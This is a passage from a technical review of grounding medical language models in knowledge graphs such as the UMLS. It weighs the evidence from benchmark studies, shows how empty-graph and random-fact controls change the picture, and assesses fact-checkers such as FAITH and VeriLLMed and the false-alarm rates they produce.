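The remaining seven systems use the graph only during training. *BALI* (2025) trains a language model to give a concept matching representations in text and in a graph. The training used 1.5 million sentences and 600,000 concepts, and improved one model's MedQA accuracy by 1.7%. SapBERT, the model trained on UMLS synonyms, used 4 million concepts.

A model trained this way needs no entity linking or retrieval when it answers a question, so it is fast and avoids the problems of missing links and placeholders. But nobody can see which triples contributed to an answer, and the model cannot cite them.

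Updating is the most serious problem, because the model keeps what it learned from an old release until someone retrains it. Even then, it is hard to confirm that the model no longer retains a withdrawn fact. Training data is therefore better suited to stable knowledge, such as that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, than to drug recommendations.

The methods can also overlap. On MedQA, QA-GNN and GreaseLM both start from SapBERT, a language model trained on UMLS synonyms, so even the version without a graph uses information from the UMLS.

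### Relations that carry causal meaning

A path between a drug and a disease can mean that the drug treats the disease, that it causes the disease, or only that the two share a category. Advice on treatment depends on what will happen if the patient takes the drug. Some UMLS labels express causes. In the 2008 edition of MEDCIN, a vocabulary for clinical records, 665 relations had the label has_causative_agent and 40 had due_to. But these labels don't show how strong the evidence is or which patients it applies to.

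*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) builds a small graph of heart and circulatory disease, with 257 claims and 15 sources of evidence. Each claim, such as "ACE inhibitors decrease blood pressure", is a node with its own identifier and fields for causal status, level of evidence, timing and the population concerned. Each node connects to the studies or guidelines that support the claim.

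The claims form causal chains. For example, an ACE inhibitor acts on an enzyme, the enzyme is part of a hormone system that affects blood pressure, and lower blood pressure reduces the risk of events such as heart attacks.

The researchers generated 80 scenarios from the graph and gave each one to GPT-5.4 with four different prompts. One prompt had no graph evidence, one had general facts such as indications and side effects, one had causal chains, and one had both. They scored 313 of the 320 planned answers.

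| Measure | No graph | General facts | Causal chains | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected treatment chosen | 94.8% | 87.3% | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| Match with the expected causal chain (F1) | Not measured | 0.579 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Claims absent from the supplied graph | Not measured | 25.9% | 19.2% | 11.4% |

The model chose the expected treatment most often when it had no graph. Much of the gap comes from ten scenarios with incomplete evidence. In these scenarios, the model identified the evidence as insufficient with every prompt, but with graph evidence it never gave the treatment in the answer key. All nine of its wrong choices with the combined prompt were in this group. Declining to recommend a treatment may be the right response to weak evidence, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean worse judgement.

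The model failed in a more worrying way when it was given causal chains without the general facts. In scenarios where a treatment worked through several pathways, it chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 100% when it had both.

The better scores for causal reasoning are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model could score well by copying. The answer key came from the same graph as the prompts, and the prompts with causal chains contained the chain that the model had to reproduce. The measure of unsupported claims is also flawed because it counted a true statement as unsupported if the statement was missing from the supplied part of the graph, and the whole graph covers only ten diseases and 15 drugs.

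## Measuring whether the graph improved the answers

Developers often report that a language model scores higher once they connect it to a medical graph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) describes "significant improvements" in diagnostic accuracy and question answering from UMLS paths. But when developers connect a graph, they usually also add trained layers, lengthen the prompt or change the instructions, and any of these can change the score even if the graph's facts are useless.

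### Four comparisons

To credit a gain to the graph, a developer has to test the same model on the same questions in several other versions.

| Version to compare with | What a gain over this version suggests |
|---|---|
| Same model, no graph | The added system as a whole helps |
| Same system, empty graph | The graph's contents help, and not just the extra layers or training |
| Same system, random facts | It matters that the facts fit the question |
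| Same model, passages of ordinary text | The graph is better than a simpler way of supplying knowledge |

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, showed that the comparison with no graph is not enough, because a model can improve even when the facts it receives are random. They took several language models designed to use facts from a graph and replaced the matching facts with random ones. One of these models, K-BERT, inserts triples into the sentence it is reading. Its F1 score for finding medical terms was 92.5% with no facts, 94.0% with matching facts, 93.9% with random facts, and 93.8% with random numbers in place of facts.

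The results were similar on most of the 12 datasets. Fu and colleagues suggest that the insertions worked as a kind of data augmentation, in which small disturbances during training make a model less dependent on exact wording. They tested older models that needed training for each task, so the finding may not apply to current models that are given facts in their prompts.

Newer models seem to use the facts they receive. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports tests of six models on questions that were not specifically medical. Under a strict instruction to rely on the supplied facts, the models scored 0.579 out of 1 with the right facts and 0.005 with the wrong ones. Without that instruction, they scored 0.627 and 0.231.

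The wording of the prompt therefore greatly affects the comparison. If a developer tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts and then supplies none, the version without a graph will score far below its actual ability. Irrelevant facts had much less effect. The score barely changed when only about half of the triples came from the right source.

Comparing the graph with ordinary text matters because a hospital may find a folder of guidelines easier to maintain. *Document-level Clinical Entity and Relation extraction via Knowledge Base-Guided Generation* (2024) reports that GPT models extracted medical terms and their relations from clinical documents more accurately with UMLS concepts in the prompt than with standard text retrieval. The UMLS is designed for matching concepts, though, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

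### Reporting in the 25 studies

Few papers describe their systems in enough detail to repeat these comparisons. Of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 84% did not report which UMLS release they used. Only 11 had public code, and only six of those allowed a reader to reconstruct how the system linked the text, chose the subgraph and gave it to the model. If one system scores a point higher than another, the cause may be a better method or different data.

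The review covered only open-access papers in English from 2020 to 2025, so it could have missed some work in clinical informatics. Its findings about the papers it covered are fairly reliable, since two researchers classified the papers independently and agreed 90.2% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers that covers the release, the filters, the linking tool and its failures, the rule for choosing paths, the size of the subgraph, the pruning method and what the system does when nothing links. These details would make a study much easier to repeat. However, the checklist does not include a test with an empty graph, random facts or ordinary text, so a paper could meet every requirement without showing that the graph's facts helped.

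### QA-GNN and GreaseLM with an empty graph

Zeng and colleagues retrained QA-GNN and GreaseLM on MedQA with six versions of the UMLS (four releases and two smaller selections of vocabularies) and with an empty graph that contained only the placeholders, serine and ethanol. Training begins from random numbers and gives a slightly different result each time, so they trained every version three times and averaged the scores.

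| System | Six UMLS versions, lowest to highest | Empty graph | Gain in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 37.5% to 38.7% | 37.4% | 0.8 points over its language model alone |
| GreaseLM | 37.7% to 39.3% | 36.7% | 0.5 points over QA-GNN |

QA-GNN did about as well with an empty graph as with the UMLS. Its score with the empty graph was within the normal variation between training runs, and on a separate set of development questions it scored 38.9% with the empty graph and 38.8% with the 2020AA release.

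The original gains of 0.8 and 0.5 points now look very small. They amount to about ten and six questions on the MedQA test set. Changing the UMLS version moved QA-GNN's score by up to 1.2 points and GreaseLM's by up to 1.6, so switching releases could alone produce a difference as large as the published gains.

GreaseLM scored between 1.0 and 2.6 points lower with the empty graph than with each of the six UMLS versions, which is some evidence that the graph helps it. But its three runs with the 2020AA release, which had the highest average, varied widely. GreaseLM was also not tested with random facts, so it may have benefited from having a varied graph to train on, as K-BERT did from random triples.

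The odd placeholders used when linking failed, serine and ethanol, probably did not lower QA-GNN's score much. It scored 37.4% with them, 38.0% with a random concept instead, and 37.9% with no retrieval in those cases.

All of this concerns old systems that score far below current models. A model that gets most questions wrong may be unable to use a correct fact, so a graph that doesn't improve QA-GNN's answers could still help a better model.

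### Ten newer models

Zeng and colleagues tested ten newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1, MedGemma, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. Each model first answered the questions on its own. The researchers then repeated only the questions it had got wrong, adding UMLS evidence to the prompt. The recovery rate is the share of these wrong answers that became right.

The evidence came in three formats: relations around the linked concepts, paths from the question to an answer, and the same paths with definitions and semantic types. The third worked best for most models on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a benchmark from Indian medical entrance exams. On PubMedQA, the relations worked best for nine of the ten models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, longer paths corrected more MedQA answers than short ones, perhaps because the intermediate concepts helped explain why an answer was right.

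In a small follow-up on MedQA, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The best format changed again for some models. Recovery rates ranged from 9.1% to 54.5%, and both extremes came from GPT-OSS-20B. Its three rates match one, six and four answers out of 11, so the sample was probably far too small to rank the formats.

Chance could also account for some of the recoveries. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random, so asking a question again with no evidence would sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. A model that picked at random from four options each time would recover 25% of its errors, and 16 of the 30 recovery rates in the follow-up were below that. Models often repeat the same mistake, so simply asking again would probably recover less than 25%. Measuring the actual rate would require asking the questions again without the graph.

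### Rescued and spoiled answers

Overall accuracy can fall even when the recovery rate is high, because the recovery rate counts only the questions that the model originally got wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without a graph. Adding facts from the graph corrects 50 of the 200 wrong answers (25%) but makes 56 of the 800 right answers wrong (7%). The recovery rate is 25%, but the model now answers 794 questions correctly, six fewer than before.

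The general formula is:

net change = (rescue rate × wrong answers) − (spoil rate × right answers)

A stronger model has fewer wrong answers for the graph to correct, so a smaller proportion of spoiled answers can cancel the gain. If the model starts with 950 right answers out of 1,000, correcting 25% of the other 50 gains only 12 or 13. Spoiling just over 1.3% of the 950 would offset that. A graph that improves a weak model can therefore make a strong one worse, even if it spoils the same proportion of right answers in both.

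Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery rates do not show which format would most improve overall accuracy. They chose the measure to focus on questions where the model's own knowledge had failed, and it is reasonable for that purpose. A hospital choosing a system would also need to know how many correct answers became wrong when the graph was added, and what kinds of mistakes they were.

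### Diagnoses from hospital notes

*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of UMLS paths on real records. Its system, DR.KNOWS, finds paths from the concepts in a patient's note to possible diagnoses. A physician selected 107 types of relation useful for diagnosis. A trained program ranks the paths by how well they fit the patient and puts the best ones in a language model's prompt.

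The language model had to produce the diagnoses that doctors had listed for intensive care patients. The table shows F1 scores for matching the medical concepts in the doctors' lists. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Model | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on the notes | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Flan-T5, trained on the notes | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| Clinical-T5, trained on the notes | 19.6 | 23.2 |
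| ChatGPT, no examples | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 21.0 | 25.3 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 21.0 | 26.0 |

Every model improved by more than QA-GNN or GreaseLM had on exam questions, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the UMLS. Gao and colleagues trained the path-ranking program on notes with known diagnoses, whereas ChatGPT was given at most five examples. The paths may therefore have given ChatGPT some of what the program had learned from those notes. This would fit the smaller gains of the T5 models, which had already been trained on such notes. Testing the models with random paths, or with a similar program trained without a graph, would have helped separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the training, but the study compared the models only with and without the selected paths.

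The result also depends on the measure. When ChatGPT was given no examples, adding the paths made its answers match the doctors' concepts better but lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, from 19.8 to 15.5.

Two medical professionals then reviewed ChatGPT's output for 92 notes. They agreed with its reasoning in 51 cases with the paths and 46 without. They found omissions in its diagnostic reasoning in 15 cases with the paths and nine without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The omissions may matter more to patients than the small improvement in reasoning, since a missed diagnosis can delay treatment.

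Some of the paths were misleading and could introduce errors. One patient had no known drug allergies, according to the note, but DR.KNOWS returned a path to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine. For the same patient, it also found a path to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis, but ChatGPT left that diagnosis out.

In a related study, *On the role of the UMLS in supporting diagnosis generation*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains. They gave UMLS paths to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for two tasks, one based on patients' health questions and the other on daily hospital notes. Both models improved on both tasks, but the largest improvement was 4%, on a score that compares the meaning of the generated and reference diagnoses.

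They also asked the models to complete UMLS paths from memory. GPT-3.5 did better than Llama 2, but its F1 score was only 10.9% for paths of one step, so it could not reproduce much of the UMLS. This is a harder test than knowing medicine, because a disease can have dozens of related concepts in the UMLS and a doctor asked to name them would also miss many.

Afshar and colleagues found that two widely used automatic scores, including ROUGE, correlated only weakly with expert judgement. A few extra points on such a score are therefore poor evidence that a doctor would find the diagnoses better.

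Cheng and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-4.1, and two smaller models with their two-round method, in which the graph first filters a model's diagnoses and then suggests others. The gains were mostly limited on real hospital notes. They were larger on DDXPlus, a collection of simulated cases that pair symptoms with diagnoses, especially when PrimeKG replaced the UMLS. Simulated cases may suit a graph better because they are tidier than real notes.

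The graph also improved the ratings that another language model, GPT-5-mini, gave the diagnoses for clarity, concision and organisation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to structure and clarity, and warn that retrieval does not guarantee better results.

### Whether strong models already know the facts

One objection to adding a public medical graph is that the best models have already learned most of what it contains. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI products for clinicians that retrieve medical sources. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the published version gives exam scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence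 and 88.4% for UpToDate.

This is only indirect evidence about graphs. The products may use different language models from the general models they were compared with, so their lower scores do not show that retrieval made them worse. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the first version accepted that general models may score highly on benchmarks but found fundamental flaws in the study's design and conclusions.

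In a more direct test, *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) compared four models on MedQA with and without PrimeKG. In one version with the graph, a program found concepts similar to the question and added their direct relations to the prompt. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote searches of the graph and corrected them if they failed.

| Model | No graph | Direct relations | Searches by GPT-4.1 |
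|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

Neither version made a clear difference to any model, although 82% of GPT-4.1's searches returned something. But the test used only 150 to 200 questions, and the margins of error were four to seven points, so it could easily miss a two-point gain. GPT-5.2 got 7.3% of questions wrong without a graph, so a gain of that size would remove more than a quarter of its errors.

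The study also shows that very small tests can be misleading. In a trial run with eight questions, the graph appeared to raise the weakest model's score by 25 points and lower the strongest model's by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases that no model could have learned about. The models scored 21% to 23% on four-option questions without the graph, about what guessing would give, and 99% to 100% with it. In another test, which mixed real textbook facts with fictional ones, the graph raised scores only on the fictional ones.

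The large gain shows that models will use a new fact when given it, but not that a real medical graph contains many facts they lack. The questions were also simple lookups. In the mixed test, a program with no language model answered every question correctly by searching the graph.

On 80 questions about 40 other fictional facts, the model scored 20% with no source and 100% with either an ordinary text passage or a graph. The graph required less use of the model, which was needed only once per fact because a program answered later questions by lookup, while the text version required the model to read a passage for every question.

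Both authors work for the company that makes the graph software they tested, so they have a reason to favour graphs. This makes their negative result on MedQA more convincing than their positive result on fictional facts.

The objection is strong for exam questions, which mostly test established knowledge. The UMLS is public, and much of its content also appears in textbooks and articles, so it probably overlaps heavily with what the models have learned.

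Models have more room to improve on patient records. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites BRIDGE, an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks with real clinical data, in which even the strongest models were unreliable at tasks resembling everyday documentation. Some of those errors may come from the model lacking medical facts, but others may come from misreading an abbreviation or a date, which a graph of medical facts would do little to prevent.

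### Sources, codes and updates

Supporters of graphs can reply that accuracy is only one reason to use them. Even if a model can already state a fact correctly, a graph could show its source, supply the right code and keep up with changes. A graph could provide these benefits without raising exam scores, but developers need to test them too.

The case for standard codes is the strongest, because the models that Born and colleagues tested often invented codes when they had no list to search. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but a hospital that exchanges records with others would still have good reason to check every code against the official list.

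Traceable sources are a weaker argument for the graphs developers have built so far, because most of these graphs do not record which vocabulary each relation came from. Even if they did, a doctor would learn only that a vocabulary such as SNOMED CT includes the relation, not which study supports it. A guideline passage may be a more useful source. Showing a path beside an answer also does not prove that the model used the path. Developers could test this by removing or changing the path and checking whether the answer changes.

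Updating the graph helps when a fact is new and the model cannot work it out another way. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this with 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of their models had finished training. The models still matched about 84% of the drugs to the right condition, mainly because drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer. Its name gives no hint of its use, and the models got it right in only one of 12 attempts, whereas a graph lookup found the answer.

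An inference from a drug's name is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but a prescription also depends on the dose, the patient's other medicines and the exact approved use. The UMLS would not supply most of these details, so a hospital would need another source of current treatment information and someone to keep it correct.

Some developers use the graph only after the model has answered. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with paths in a biomedical graph to help developers find the model's mistakes. The graph can be valuable for this purpose even if it never raises the model's score.

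## Checking a model's output against the graph

A program checks a language model's answer by comparing its statements with the relations in the graph. It then passes the answer, flags a statement for someone to review, or withholds the answer.

### From an answer to a score

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH on the 2025AA release of the UMLS. It works in four steps:

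1. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the answer into claims and writes each one as a triple, such as (dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis).
2. The program links both concepts to UMLS concept identifiers.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two concepts in the graph.
4. It scores the claim from that path, then averages the scores of all the claims in the answer.

The score for one claim is:

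claim score = *S* ÷ (sum of the penalties along the path)

*S* measures how similar in meaning the relations on the path are to the relation in the claim. Each step adds a penalty, so longer paths give lower scores. The penalty is larger if the step passes through a very general concept or uses a relation that rarely occurs near the one in the claim. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests that the graph contradicts the claim.

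These adjustments matter because a path alone is weak support for a claim. Cheng and colleagues report that the most connected concepts in their UMLS graph have about 33,000 direct neighbours on average, out of 407,000 concepts. Two unrelated diseases can therefore be only two steps apart, linked through one of these concepts.

The type of relation matters even more. Zhou and colleagues point out that "indication" and "contraindication" can each connect a drug directly to a disease but have opposite meanings. FAITH relies on word embeddings to distinguish them. Opposites often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, so a safer checker would also have explicit rules for relations like these.

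Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 exam questions, and FAITH's scores agreed fairly well with their ratings (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). In each answer they considered less than fully factual, the clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim. FAITH found 59% of these claims, and 65% of the claims it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of the answers, but this would often happen by chance if an answer contained only six or seven claims.

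Zhou and colleagues also tried withholding GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers to MedQA questions. This raised accuracy more than withholding the answers about which the model was least certain. They withheld between 5% and 50% of the answers, and at 50%, half of the users would get no answer.

### A blood pressure drug, claim by claim

Suppose a pregnant woman with high blood pressure asks a chatbot what to take, and it replies:

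> Take Zestril, 10 mg a day, to lower your blood pressure. It will also lower your LDL cholesterol.

RxNorm can identify the ingredient of the brand-name drug Zestril. The heart disease graph that Mumtaz and colleagues built has the other relation types needed, including indications and contraindications. The cholesterol claim comes from a sample answer in their paper.

| Check | What the program looks for | Result |
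|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | The drug in Zestril | Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor |
| Indication | A relation from lisinopril or its class to high blood pressure | Supported |
| Other benefit | A relation from lisinopril to lower LDL cholesterol | Not found, so flag |
| Contraindication | Conditions in which ACE inhibitors are unsafe, compared with the patient's record | Pregnancy, so withhold |

A program that checked only the claims in the chatbot's answer would confirm that lisinopril treats high blood pressure and flag the remark about cholesterol. It would miss the most important problem, the drug's danger in pregnancy, because the chatbot did not mention pregnancy. To find that danger, the program has to go from the recommended drug up to its class, collect the contraindications and compare them with the patient's record.

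The program would need a separate source to check the dose, since RxNorm gives only the strength of each tablet.

### Screening for harmful claims

In a well-known test of graph-based screening, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues screened the output of language models trained on deliberately planted medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based, the screen compares a model's output with fixed relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. It works with any language model, runs in near real time on consumer hardware, and lets people see the basis for its results.

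The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the screen's F1 score as 85.7% and its precision as 81.3%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply a precision of about 80%, but at either precision roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

That proportion depends on how much of the text is harmful, so it would change in ordinary use. If half of the tested text was harmful, for example, the screen must have flagged more than a fifth of the harmless text. Planted misinformation may also be easier to detect than a model's ordinary mistakes, such as recommending the right drug for the wrong patient.

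### Finding patterns of error with VeriLLMed

Xiang and colleagues built VeriLLMed to compare a model's reasoning with a graph. It is meant for developers, who often lack the training to judge whether a step in that reasoning makes medical sense. Five developers advised on the design over six months.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini answer 530 diagnosis questions from MedQA and write its reasoning for each one as a chain of concepts and relations. VeriLLMed matched these concepts to the 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms in a biomedical graph called iBKH. It then found the shortest paths from the concepts in the question to the correct diagnosis, and a language model removed the paths that were irrelevant to the case.

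Comparing the model's chain with these reference paths reveals three types of error:

- **Missing error:** the model leaves out a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the wrong one it chose.
- **Relation error:** the model goes from one concept to another that cannot be reached from it in the graph.
- **Branch error:** the model goes from a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis to one that does not.

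The interface shows how common each type is and which concepts are most often involved, so developers can look for patterns across many cases. One developer found that the model often misinterpreted fever. It tended to choose an infection even when the other findings pointed to an immune or inflammatory disease. He added a few worked examples of such cases to the prompt, and accuracy on the 530 questions rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

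Another developer noticed that the model treated itching mainly as a sign of skin disease, although itching can also be a sign of a disease affecting the whole body. Adding examples of this kind raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.5%.

These gains amount to about 15 and 21 questions. Xiang and colleagues state that the two cases were not controlled tests. Nobody tried adding unrelated examples, which might also have helped. The developers also measured the improvement on the same questions where they had found the pattern.

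Six other people with experience in AI research then tried the system. All six said it suited their way of debugging better than reading wrong answers one by one. Some asked for a graph with wider coverage, and two said developers might struggle with some of the medical terms. None was described as a practising clinician, so the interviews are better evidence that the tool is convenient than that its medical judgements are right.

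VeriLLMed also needs the correct diagnosis to build the reference paths. Developers can therefore use it to improve a model on test questions, but not to screen advice to a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

### When the graph has no matching relation

A missing relation does not prove that a claim is false, and treating it as proof is the most common mistake in designing a checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, separates claims that lack support from claims that contradict what is already known. A graph that has no relation between a drug and a side effect may be incomplete. It contradicts the claim that the drug causes the side effect only if it contains a relation that cannot be true at the same time as the claim.

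Even a contradiction with the graph does not always show that a model's output is wrong. The UMLS keeps conflicting relations from its source vocabularies, so a checker would need a rule for choosing between those vocabularies.

Developers differ in how they handle claims they cannot match to the graph. FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it cannot link one of the concepts, and leaves the claim out of the average. This avoids marking a claim wrong just because it could not be linked, but an answer with one well-supported claim and nine unverifiable ones could get a high score. *VeriSim* (2026) describes a UMLS-based checker for simulated patients that passes vague statements such as "I feel weird" because they contain nothing to verify. Passing vague statements is sensible for a patient's complaint but would be risky for a doctor's recommendation.

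In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found that gaps in a graph can produce false contradictions. Their program first checks a claim against the passages the model retrieved, then against a graph. They compared a graph designed for drug research, which covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in the claims, with BioPortal, a collection of medical ontologies, which covered 94.2%.

| Model that wrote the answers | Contradicted claims, text only | With the drug research graph | With BioPortal |
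|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 13.5% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 9.1% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs mainly to coverage. The Meditron result fits this explanation well, but the drug research graph halved the share of contradicted claims for Med-Qwen2. The program also scored claims differently for the two graphs, so coverage is probably only part of the explanation.

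With BioPortal, the program let the graph score override the text score only if the text score was above 0.7 (strong support for the claim) and the graph score was below 0.3 (very little support). One example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The text score was 0.93 because the retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children. The graph score was only 0.05. The combined score was 0.18, and the program correctly rejected the claim.

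This rule applied to about 12% of the claims that the program could link to the graph. It can only lower a claim's score, so it doesn't explain why BioPortal led to fewer contradicted claims than text alone. Until that difference is explained, the aspirin example is better evidence for the rule than the percentages are.

The graph was most useful for claims about drugs. When the text and graph verdicts differed, the graph verdict was correct for 72% of claims about side effects and 68% of claims about treatments. Using the graph made the verdict worse for 23% of general claims about lifestyle, often because of a loose connection in a hierarchy. A developer could therefore use the graph for drug claims and check lifestyle advice in other ways.

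### True facts that do not fit the patient

A claim can match the graph and still be wrong for the patient, as with lisinopril in pregnancy. *CuraView* (2026) distinguishes statements that contradict established knowledge from those that contradict the source document, such as the patient's record. A medical graph can help only with the first kind. The UMLS cannot reveal, for example, that a discharge summary lists warfarin when the patient's record lists apixaban.

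The checker therefore needs the patient's record as well as the graph. The checker in *VeriSim* gives its language model the patient's full record and the matching UMLS entries. A graph that records the population for each claim, as Mumtaz and colleagues' graph does, would also let a program check whether the claim applies to the patient.

Checking output against medical text has the same problem. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that compare claims with passages from medical articles and textbooks. Even with the best search tool, only 14.5% of the passages met all the study's standards for useful evidence. The main difficulties were finding passages about the right condition and population, and finding passages that directly supported or contradicted the claim.

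They give the example of an adult ibuprofen dose of 400 mg every six hours. The program may find only a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare the two, it has to assume a weight and decide whether the passage applies to adults.

### Wrong concepts and old releases

A linking error can make a checker pass a dangerous claim. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine relieves itching and anxiety. If a model recommends hydroxyzine for high blood pressure and a loose text match links the name to hydralazine, the checker will find the indication and pass the claim. The checker should show the reviewer which concepts it matched and require confirmation when two drugs have similar names.

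Using the same linking tool to write and check an answer makes errors harder to catch. If the tool mistakes one drug for another during writing, it will probably repeat the mistake during the check, and the two results will match.

A checker that uses an old release of the graph can flag correct recommendations and pass ones that doctors have since abandoned. For example, a 2025 release probably lacks the approved use of pivekimab sunirine, a blood cancer drug approved in 2026, so the checker could flag a correct recommendation to use it. Recording the release with every verdict would let a hospital find and recheck the affected answers after an update.

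### Advice that the model leaves out

Checking a model's claims against the graph cannot detect missing advice, because there is no claim to check. If a patient describes crushing chest pain and the chatbot gives only accurate facts about indigestion, every claim may pass even though the patient needs an ambulance.

In the sample answer by Mumtaz and colleagues, the model recommends lisinopril and mentions dry cough as a side effect, but not high blood potassium. Their scoring system detects the omission only because the answer key lists both side effects. Similarly, VeriLLMed can find missing concepts because it starts from the correct diagnosis.

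Because the FAITH score is an average, a model can score higher by leaving out a true warning that the graph supports only weakly.

For known types of advice, developers can also check for missing warnings. A program takes the recommended drug and the patient's record, lists the warnings that should appear, and checks whether the answer contains them. Clinicians would have to choose the warnings, because a drug can have dozens of side effects and a patient warned about all of them may miss the important one. Studies of care would be needed to determine whether an omission harms patients.

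### False alarms when errors are rare

A checker that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if the model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and the checker catches 90% of the false claims but also flags 10% of the true ones. It would flag 18 false claims and 98 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
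| True claims | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags (about 16%) are right. If 200 of the claims were false instead, the same checker would raise 260 flags and be right about 180 of them (69%). As models make fewer false claims, a larger share of the flags will be wrong, even if the checker works as well as before.

Huang and colleagues' results show this effect with real medical answers. Clinicians had marked the errors in 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy care. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 as a checker, using medical text as evidence. On a smaller set with a balanced mix of true and false claims, 56.4% of its flags were right. On the full set, where errors were much rarer, only about 6% were right, judging by its reported scores. Some of the other flags may have been real errors that the clinicians missed, but probably too few to explain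 the whole difference.

The checker also missed most of the errors when it flagged only claims that the evidence contradicted, finding 25.6% of them in the balanced set and 17.0% in the full set. When it flagged claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence as well, it found 55.8% in the balanced set and 45.1% in the full set, but the share of its flags that were correct in the full set fell to about 3%.

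Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few errors. In the invented example, five out of six flags are wrong, so clinicians may start to ignore them, including the 18 that are correct. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of the true claims instead of 10%, it would raise about 28 flags, and 18 would still be correct. A hospital could move towards this by checking only high-risk claims, such as contraindications, and flagging only direct conflicts.

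## Why winning a quiz did not make Watson good at medicine

Watson had early versions of many of the parts described so far. It recognised names in text, searched for evidence and checked each possible answer, and its medical versions used the UMLS. IBM's team worked on the quiz system for almost four years, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. Yet the most advanced medical version with published exam results answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. One explanation is that caring for patients differs from a quiz in ways a quiz score doesn't measure. Another is that Watson was a weak system by today's standards, in which case we can infer little about current models from its difficulties.

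### From clue to buzzer

One of Watson's clues was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Nixon. Ferrucci and colleagues describe how the system got from a clue to an answer:

1. Parse the clue's grammar and find the word that indicates the type of answer. Here the word is "he", so the answer should be a man.
2. Search a large store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, along with some databases.
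3. Collect several hundred candidate answers from the results.
4. Set aside the least plausible candidates using quick tests, leaving about 100.
5. Search again for passages that mention each candidate together with the words of the clue, and score this evidence.
6. Merge different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then rank the answers and estimate how likely the top one is to be right.
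7. Decide whether to press the buzzer.

More than 50 scoring programs worked on the fifth step, because none was reliable on its own. For the clue about the pardon, Watson found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but another that compared the grammar of the clue and the passage favoured Nixon as the person pardoned. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

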